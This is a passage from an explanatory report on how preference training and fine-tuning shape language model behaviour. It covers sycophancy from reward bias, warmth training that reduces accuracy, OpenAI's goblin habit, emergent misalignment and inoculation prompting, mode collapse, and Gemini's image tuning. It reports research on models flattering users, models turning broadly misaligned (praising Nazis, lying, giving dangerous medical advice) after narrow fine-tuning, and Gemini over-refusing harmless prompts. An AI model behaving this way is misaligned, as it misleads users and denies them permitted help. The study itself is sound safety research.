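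where Z is the average over all answers. If agreement tends to earn the higher reward, optimization increases it. If correction does, the same optimization reduces agreement. Because the formula averages exponentials, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh a lower average. What the model already knows matters as well. In the business-plan example, flattery rose from 20% to 40%, but with the same rewards a model that starts at 0.1% ends at only 0.27%.

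Whether the reward favours agreement or correction depends on how strongly raters feel, as well as on which answer usually wins. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, and only 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative because near-unanimous rejection counts for much more than a mild preference. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly will therefore score correction higher on average.

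Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models. For each factual question with a false suggestion attached, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with the reward models. Agreement received the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They also ran best-of-n sampling separately on the prompts where agreement scored higher and those where correction did. As n grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second. The instructed answers were not a natural sample, but the best-of-n result is good evidence that the measured bias drives sycophancy.

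It also counts against a stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a preprint which argues that sycophancy is built into training on positive preferences and that no amount of preference data can eliminate it. More of the same data would preserve a bias that raters share. But on most of the prompts tested, the reward was already higher for truthful answers, and optimizing it made the model less sycophantic.

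Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that agreement gets its largest boost when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. Thumbs-up data is collected this way, so the user with the flawed business plan also rates the response to it.

### Warmth and accuracy

Supervised fine-tuning, like preference training, can link a pleasant manner with wrong answers, even though it uses no reward model and no comparisons. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while preserving its facts. In the prompt, printed in their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they asked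 for the manner of the user's "closest and most supportive friend". They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, a Qwen model and a Mistral model.

Each model answered questions with known answers before and after this training. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of an error by 7.43 percentage points on average, and the increase varied by test:

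| Test | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is well above the overall average. When asked whether shop-bought vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat, a warm Llama model first said it was glad to get the question, then answered that many of them can.

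General damage from fine-tuning does not explain these results. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They wrote shorter replies, but their error rate was still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on a cold, direct rewrite of the same conversations, and the error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

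The rewrite instructions asked for empathy and for "acknowledging and validating" feelings, which is already close to agreement. A friendly style without validation might reduce accuracy less, but the experiment did not test this separately. It also started with assistants that had already been through post-training. Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between warmth and lower accuracy: people who write warmly may often avoid contradicting others, so that models learn the pattern in pretraining, or earlier preference training may have taught the models to put harmony first. Repeating the experiment on base models would help distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, imitating example answers was enough to bring out the problem, so replacing RLHF with this kind of training would not guarantee that developers could change a model's tone without affecting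 its accuracy.

### Measuring sycophancy and training it down

Sycophancy is easier to measure than the events of April 2025 suggest. A developer can ask a model factual questions with and without a false suggestion from the user and compare the error rates, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

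A developer who can measure agreement during training can also penalise it. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is beta × log(m1 / m0), whenever that is positive. In the business-plan example, this penalty is 0.10, exactly the gap between the two scores, and it brings flattery back from 40% to the original 20%. Reducing flattery to 1% would take a penalty of about 0.42. They did not test their penalty in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

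The penalty on agreement needs a detector, which is another proxy. Agreement can be implicit in what an answer leaves out, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn forms of flattery that the detector misses. The penalty should also apply only when the user is wrong, or the model will learn to contradict people who are right. For trivia and medical exam questions, the developer can look up the answer. But OpenAI noted in its second post that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and most of those questions have no answer key.

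## The goblin habit: a reward that spread beyond its setting

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in its metaphors. OpenAI traced this habit to a single reward designed for an optional personality, whereas it had blamed the flattery of April 2025 on a combination of changes. The reward applied only in that personality's training, but the habit also appeared in ordinary answers.

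### Finding the reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, dates the first clear signs of the habit to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

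A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. A second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", a personality whose system prompt told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

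A prompt that asks for playful language could cause some of this gap without any special training. OpenAI therefore compared answers its models had written during reinforcement learning, matching those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher, though this percentage doesn't measure how much higher.

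OpenAI does not say how it built this reward. The scores may have come from a model trained on human comparisons, from a language model following written instructions, or from something else, so the episode is not evidence that human raters like goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes the reward as meant to flag good answers, which suggests a general measure of quality, but OpenAI describes it more narrowly as a way to encourage one personality.

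The audit doesn't separate the effect of the word "goblin" from that of playfulness, which the reward was supposed to favour. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answer again would distinguish the two effects, but OpenAI reports no such test. The distinction may have made little difference to what the model learned, since training reinforces whatever regularly accompanies a high score.

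### How the habit got out

OpenAI found that creature mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. This is compatible with the 78-fold gap. For example, if a goblin appears in one in 100 Nerdy answers and one in 8,000 others, and both rates triple, goblins become more common in both groups, but Nerdy answers are still 80 times as likely to contain one.

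The training objective doesn't reward this spread. In the formula for the optimal policy, each prompt has its own rewards, so a bonus for goblins under the Nerdy prompt leaves the optimal policy for every other prompt unchanged. But all prompts share one set of parameters, so the habit can still spread, and a KL penalty would do little to prevent it. In the invented example, tripling the word's rate adds a penalty of about 0.013 × beta per answer under the Nerdy prompt and only 0.00016 × beta elsewhere, because the word is so rare there.

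The habit also spread through reused outputs. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which it rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contained the tic, and the model then produced the tic more often. Some of those answers became fine-tuning examples, which made the model even more likely to produce it. The model learns to imitate the whole example, including mentions of goblins that were unrelated to why the answer was kept.

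OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI did not measure how much each route contributed. The parallel rise suggests that shared parameters were enough to start the spread, and the fine-tuning data would explain how the habit passed from one model to the next. This is OpenAI's own account. Nobody outside the company appears to have replicated it, and outsiders lack the reward and training data needed to do so. A proper test would compare two models trained identically except for the Nerdy reward.

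### The repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. In training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words.

Those changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked much more like a goblin.

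Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the habit at once, and the company instructed the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction became public on GitHub a few days before OpenAI explained it. The instruction appeared twice in base instructions more than 3,500 words long, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

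Retiring a personality removes the prompt that brings out a habit most strongly, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. An instruction also leaves them unchanged and, like a ban on em dashes, works only to the extent that the model obeys it. OpenAI published a command that removes the goblin ban from Codex for anyone who wants to "let the creatures run free". Removing the reward and filtering the data address the cause, but they help only models trained afterwards.

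### Narrow training with broad effects

Controlled experiments have produced a much more serious kind of spread. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment.

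Two control datasets helped to locate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. The researchers suggested that it mattered whether an innocent motive could explain the answer.

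Other narrow datasets have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data of this kind. Each model answered 168 prompts outside its training topic, with eight answers per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas the goblin habit began with a reward. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or bad advice on health, law or car maintenance. Many of these runs produced broad misalignment. The researchers argue that the training probably drew on something the model already contained, because a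 reward is only a number and conveys far less than a written example.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. They named the feature that most strongly controlled misalignment "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it was active mainly on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

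On this account, a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text. When it is then trained on examples of bad code or bad advice, shifting towards a malicious character makes those examples more probable. Training therefore favours the shift, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviour.

Later work mostly supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening a single feature. When they searched a million web documents for the source of those features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning, so they can't simply be a by-product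 of it.

The effect may be less stable than these results suggest. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), realignment also looked almost immediate at first, but differences in the length of the training answers largely explained it. After matching the lengths, the experimenters could switch models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. The goblin case is also different in kind, because nobody has shown that a persona feature caused the creatures to appear in ordinary answers, and a rewarded word could spread without any change in the model's character.

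In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to teach a model the narrow task without the broad damage. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned. Changing the prompts in the training data has worked better.

### Inoculation prompting

Two groups published this remedy in October 2025, both calling it inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning, a developer edits the training examples to include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that instruction out after training.

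In the simplest test in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capitals. With no added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When they added an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish, almost never in capitals.

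They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. Broad misalignment almost disappeared, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The instruction had to describe the fault, as one that mentioned writing code but not errors made no useful difference.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Supervised fine-tuning raises the score of each token in an example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 90%, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.10, so training does less to make the model use Spanish in general. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found a matching pattern in *Inoculation Prompting*. In four of five cases, instructions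 that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

The Nerdy training looks like accidental inoculation, since the rewarded answers were accompanied by a prompt asking for playful language. It may have failed because the quoted parts of the prompt ask for playfulness but never mention creatures, so each goblin would have been nearly as unexpected with the prompt as without it. Any answers reused without the prompt would have lost even that protection. Both explanations are guesses, and the October papers tested only supervised fine-tuning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in its production reinforcement learning and found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment.

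Developers can only inoculate a model against faults they know about before training, and OpenAI did not know about the goblins. Inoculation is also sensitive to wording. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems in which the user was always right and the answer praised them. The model learned to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this sycophancy, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when prompted to.

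The behaviour can return without such a request. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt while training it on insecure code. The trained model later gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. Using an invented word for the instruction doesn't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up "quarantine" token to contain the behaviour, but every related cue the experimenters tried raised misalignment.

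Mixing in good data can likewise hide the problem from tests that lack the right cue. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and ordinary helpful answers the rest, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. A system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string raised the rate to 22.3%. They also cite earlier work in which RLHF, applied after the harmful training, left a model misaligned only in certain contexts, so tests outside those contexts would miss it.

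Developers want a personality's traits to appear only with its prompt, so it matters which prompts trigger them. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict this in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. Their inoculated Qwen models with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored. Across many other prompts, the return of misalignment had a correlation of 0.67 with how similar the prompt's wording was to the training prompt, and 0.89 with how similar the model's internal states were just before it answered. For a habit of writing in capitals, the correlations were −0.24 and 0.90, so a developer who checked only prompts worded like the training prompt would have checked the wrong ones.

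## Jokes, random choices and pictures of people: controlling the spread of outputs

A single goblin did no harm, and the habit became a fault only because it turned up in so many answers. Some requests call for a certain spread of outputs from the start. Someone who asks a chatbot for a joke every morning wants different jokes, and a simulated die should land on each number equally often. A set of pictures of football players should show a realistic range of people. As with the coin toss described earlier, no single output can meet or miss such a goal, so raters can't express it by comparing two outputs.

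Suppose the reference model answers "4" to half of all requests for a die roll and gives each other number 10% of the time. In principle, unequal rewards could even out these frequencies. Each other number would need a reward beta × log 5 higher than the reward for 4, according to the formula for the optimal policy. That is 0.40 when beta is 0.25. But the required difference depends on how often the reference model outputs 4, which a rater comparing two rolls can't see.

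### How a taste for the familiar removes variety

In practice, trained models often become less varied than the reference model. They give a few typical answers where many would be acceptable, a fault that researchers call mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it partly to raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias, and they model the reward as

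r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + alpha × log reference(y | x)

The reference model learned from a vast amount of human text, so the probability it gives an answer serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. Alpha is the weight that raters put on typicality. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r / beta). The typicality part of that factor is exp((alpha / beta) × log reference), which equals the reference probability raised to the power alpha / beta. Combining the two powers gives

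policy(y | x) is proportional to reference(y | x)^(1 + alpha / beta) × exp(quality(x, y) / beta)

Take four equally good jokes, which the reference model tells 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time. With alpha at 0.5 and beta at 0.25, the exponent is 3. The cubes of the four probabilities are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1, so dividing by 0.1 gives the new shares. A lower beta makes the result more extreme:

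| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Trained policy, beta 0.25 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |
| Trained policy, beta 0.1 | 84% | 15% | 1.3% | 0.02% |

Two people who each ask the reference model for a joke get the same one 30% of the time, compared with 49% for the policy trained at beta 0.25. Yet the raters whose preferences produced this change are only mildly biased. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with an alpha of 0.5, they pick joke A over joke D two times in three, and over joke B 54% of the time.

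If raters had no preference for typical text, alpha would be zero and the shares would stay at 40, 30, 20 and 10%. If they slightly preferred novelty, alpha would be negative and training would make the shares more even. At an alpha of −0.25, the exponent would be zero and each joke would get 25%.

### How strong the bias is

To estimate alpha, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated alpha at 0.57 and 0.65, using two base models to measure typicality. As the gap in typicality between two answers went from one standard deviation below average to one above, the chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage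 points.

In four other preference datasets, raters preferred the more typical answer 54 to 62% of the time. One of those datasets used GPT-4's judgments instead of people's, so the bias isn't purely human. Some of this preference may not be bias, since typical text can also be clearer, and matching answers on correctness doesn't control for clarity.

These alphas can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. At a beta of 0.25, the exponent would be 1.02, which would barely change the shares of the four jokes. Raising the exponent to 3 would require a beta of about 0.003. The estimates are good evidence that raters favor typical text, but they don't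 show how much of the collapse this preference causes.

Supervised fine-tuning also reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues measured this in the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, the open recipe described earlier, by having each version of the 70-billion-parameter model continue poems. Their score is 100% minus the average similarity between answers, calculated with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The base model scored 45.4%, which fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Each stage roughly halved the score, but the larger drop in points came before the model had seen any preference data. Some of the base model's variety probably came from failing to do as asked, so not all of the loss matters.

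Researchers had noticed the loss of variety well before this explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that RLHF can cause mode collapse, including work by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues first published in 2023. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists concentrated output as a characteristic of RLHF models.

### Whether the objective collapses by design

Some researchers attribute mode collapse to the training objective itself rather than to typicality bias in the data. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues make this claim in the title of their ICLR 2026 paper, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning.

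The formula for the optimum shows how small errors could have this effect. Suppose two jokes are equally good and equally likely, but the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.1 higher. That gap corresponds to raters preferring it only 52.5% of the time. At a beta of 0.02, the optimal policy produces that joke exp(0.1 / 0.02), or about 148, times as often as the other.

Such gaps may be common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. The scores of leading reward models tracked the average human rating less well among answers of similar quality. Part of that drop is expected, because correlations fall when ratings vary less. Still, Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to answers people like equally, and training then magnifies the difference.

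*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the optimal policy gives every option a nonzero probability if the reference model does. The proof is sound, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. Joke D keeps a share of 0.02% in the last row of the table, so almost nobody would ever hear it. The same property means that a finite reward can't remove a banned phrase entirely, and can leave it too common to ignore.

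### Asking for several answers at once

Raising the temperature, a setting in the sampling software, flattens the model's probabilities before each token is drawn. This makes outputs more varied, but it also makes senseless tokens more likely, and Jiang and colleagues note that high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. If the setting applied to whole answers instead of individual tokens, a temperature of 3 would exactly undo the exponent of 3 in the joke example.

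Zhang and colleagues instead change the request, in a method they call verbalized sampling. They prompt the model for five responses, each with its probability, and the software can then draw one according to those probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt. It answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, and a request for a list with the most typical list, which at least contains several jokes. If the prompt also requires probabilities, the response should be close to the distribution of jokes the model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text.

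By the embedding measure, verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. Zhang and colleagues also paid people to rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
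| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list achieved 93% of the improvement, so the probabilities added little. They mattered more for poems and stories. Each figure is based on only 30 pairs, and each task used a different model, so the differences between tasks may be due to the models.

An independent study, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), had less favourable results for verbalized sampling. It left the method out of its main experiments because a plain request for all the answers worked about as well or better. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities in up to 100 answers with the plain request, and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Most of that gap seems to come from the wording or placement of the prompt, because a plain version in the system prompt covered only 76.3%.

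Asking for more variety can make outputs less accurate and lower their quality. In Zhang and colleagues' own test of questions such as "Name a US state", repeatedly asking for one answer covered 10% of the correct answers on average, while asking for a plain list covered 64% and verbalized sampling covered 67%. The share of answers that were correct fell from about 100% to 96% with either kind of list. Quality also fell in weaker models. On a 100-point scale, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge, verbalized sampling lowered the quality of Llama 3.1 70B's jokes from 84.3 to 76.4, while GPT-4.1's jokes lost less than a point.

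The correct distribution for a die roll is known exactly, so Zhang and colleagues had models simulate 600 rolls and measured the KL divergence from equal frequencies. This is 0 for an even result and 1.79 for a die that always lands on the same number. Requesting one roll at a time gave an average divergence of 0.926, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly answered 4. Asking for a plain list of rolls reduced the divergence to 0.058, and verbalized sampling reduced it to 0.027. A fair die rolled 600 times would average about 0.004, so the results were visibly uneven even with the best method. Rolls can also be predictable when their frequencies are even, since a model that lists five different numbers every time will produce fairly even totals. A program with a random number generator avoids both problems.

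Training a model on examples of real human behaviour can reproduce that behaviour better than prompting does. Zhang and colleagues had models play people deciding how much to donate to a charity, and compared the spread of donations with that in 200 real conversations. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, single requests averaged 0.390 and the better version of verbalized sampling averaged 0.198. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on 739 other conversations from the same dataset, scored 0.119. Of the nine larger models tested, only DeepSeek-R1 did better, scoring 0.114 with verbalized sampling.

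### Sameness across models

Asking several models may not give a user much more variety, because their answers can be alike too. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers per request from each of 25 models, using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

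Jiang and colleagues don't establish what causes the sameness, but they suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote. If so, the sameness could come from any stage of training, not just RLHF.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, object that the similarity scores lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in the original data, even with a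 sampling method meant to add variety. The models do repeat themselves, but by less than the first comparison suggested. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

Jiang and colleagues also did not measure how varied people's answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues sampled 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared it to a river, but people have used that metaphor since antiquity. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers for comparison but abandoned the results because they suspected that most submissions came from language models.

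They also tested whether rewording the request would help. Telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would say, reduced the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

### Rewarding variety, and when to avoid it

Training can reward variety if the reward depends on more than the answer itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy currently gives it. A rare outcome then gets a larger reward each time it appears, and its probability rises until the ratio of reward to probability is equal for all outcomes. Without a KL penalty, the four equally good jokes would each end up with a probability of 25%, regardless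 of the probabilities the reference model gave them.

The drawback is that probability becomes proportional to reward, so mediocre answers still appear. If one excellent joke has a reward of 1 and 100 dull ones have a reward of 0.1 each, the dull jokes make up about 91% of the output. Other methods therefore aim for both variety and quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) is an earlier example, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) pursues both with what it calls mode-conditioned reinforcement learning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also treats too much spread as a fault.

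Developers often want less variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much variety produces random, unhelpful responses. The exponent that makes jokes worse can improve factual answers. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. An exponent of 3 increases the correct answer's share to 98%, even if raters can't tell which answer is right. But if the model gives a myth 60% of the time and the truth 40% of the time, the same exponent reduces the truth's share to 23%.

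So the right amount of variety depends on the request. A developer who increased it everywhere would get better jokes and more wrong capitals.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot varied the people in its pictures even when the prompt had already settled who they should be. Gizmodo (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Morris (2024) reported on 22 February, in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, that Google had paused the feature.

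Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained what had gone wrong the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature, which was built on an image model called Imagen 2, to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts, a fault known as over-refusal.

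A prompt can fix some features of a picture and leave others open. Raghavan's example of "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies the person's race but not their age or sex, or the breed of dog. A prompt about a historical subject can imply a person's likely appearance without mentioning it. A developer who wants a realistic range therefore needs a different target distribution for each prompt, and encouraging variety across all prompts will be wrong wherever the prompt leaves little room for it.

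Nobody has shown that RLHF caused this episode. Raghavan refers only to "tuning", which could mean further training or changes to users' prompts. Typicality bias would have pushed outputs the other way, towards the most common kind of person in the training data.

Google has since replaced Imagen 2, so the episode doesn't show how well image models handle such prompts in 2026. Testing a current model would require generating many pictures for each prompt, including prompts that specify who the people are and prompts that don't. A few pictures prove little. If half the footballers should be women, even a perfect generator will show only men in about one of every sixteen sets of four pictures.

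## Marking the faulty sentence: feedback on parts of an answer

Comparisons between whole answers can't show where a fault lies. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked raters to mark the faulty text and label what was wrong with it, then trained a model on those marks. This kept RLHF's basic method but replaced the single judgment of each answer with feedback on its parts.

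### Marks, scores and weights

The main task was to answer ambiguous factual questions using Wikipedia passages supplied with each one. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model from Google, on 1,000 human-written answers. For each of another 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions, paid workers marked the errors in one answer from this model. They highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and statements that the passages contradicted or didn't support. They also recorded information from the passages that the answer should have included but didn't.

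Two workers who marked the same 300 answers seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% on whether an answer was complete. Wu and colleagues therefore scored relevance by sub-sentence, factuality by sentence, and completeness by whole answer.

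Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The relevance model gives +1 to each sub-sentence it classifies as error-free and −1 to any other, and the factuality model does the same for sentences. The completeness model, trained on pairs of answers, gives the whole answer one score. This model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs, while an ordinary preference model, trained on the same workers' overall comparisons, predicted only 57.2% of their choices. However, Wu and colleagues built the completeness pairs automatically, which may have made them easier to predict. Marking errors in one answer took a worker about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as comparing four answers to one question.

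During reinforcement learning, each score goes to the last token of the text it covers:

reward at token t = sum of (weight × score) for every segment ending at t − beta × log(policy / reference)

The default weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. A token in the middle of a clause gets only the KL term, while the last token of a sentence also gets relevance and factuality scores.

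### One false sentence out of three

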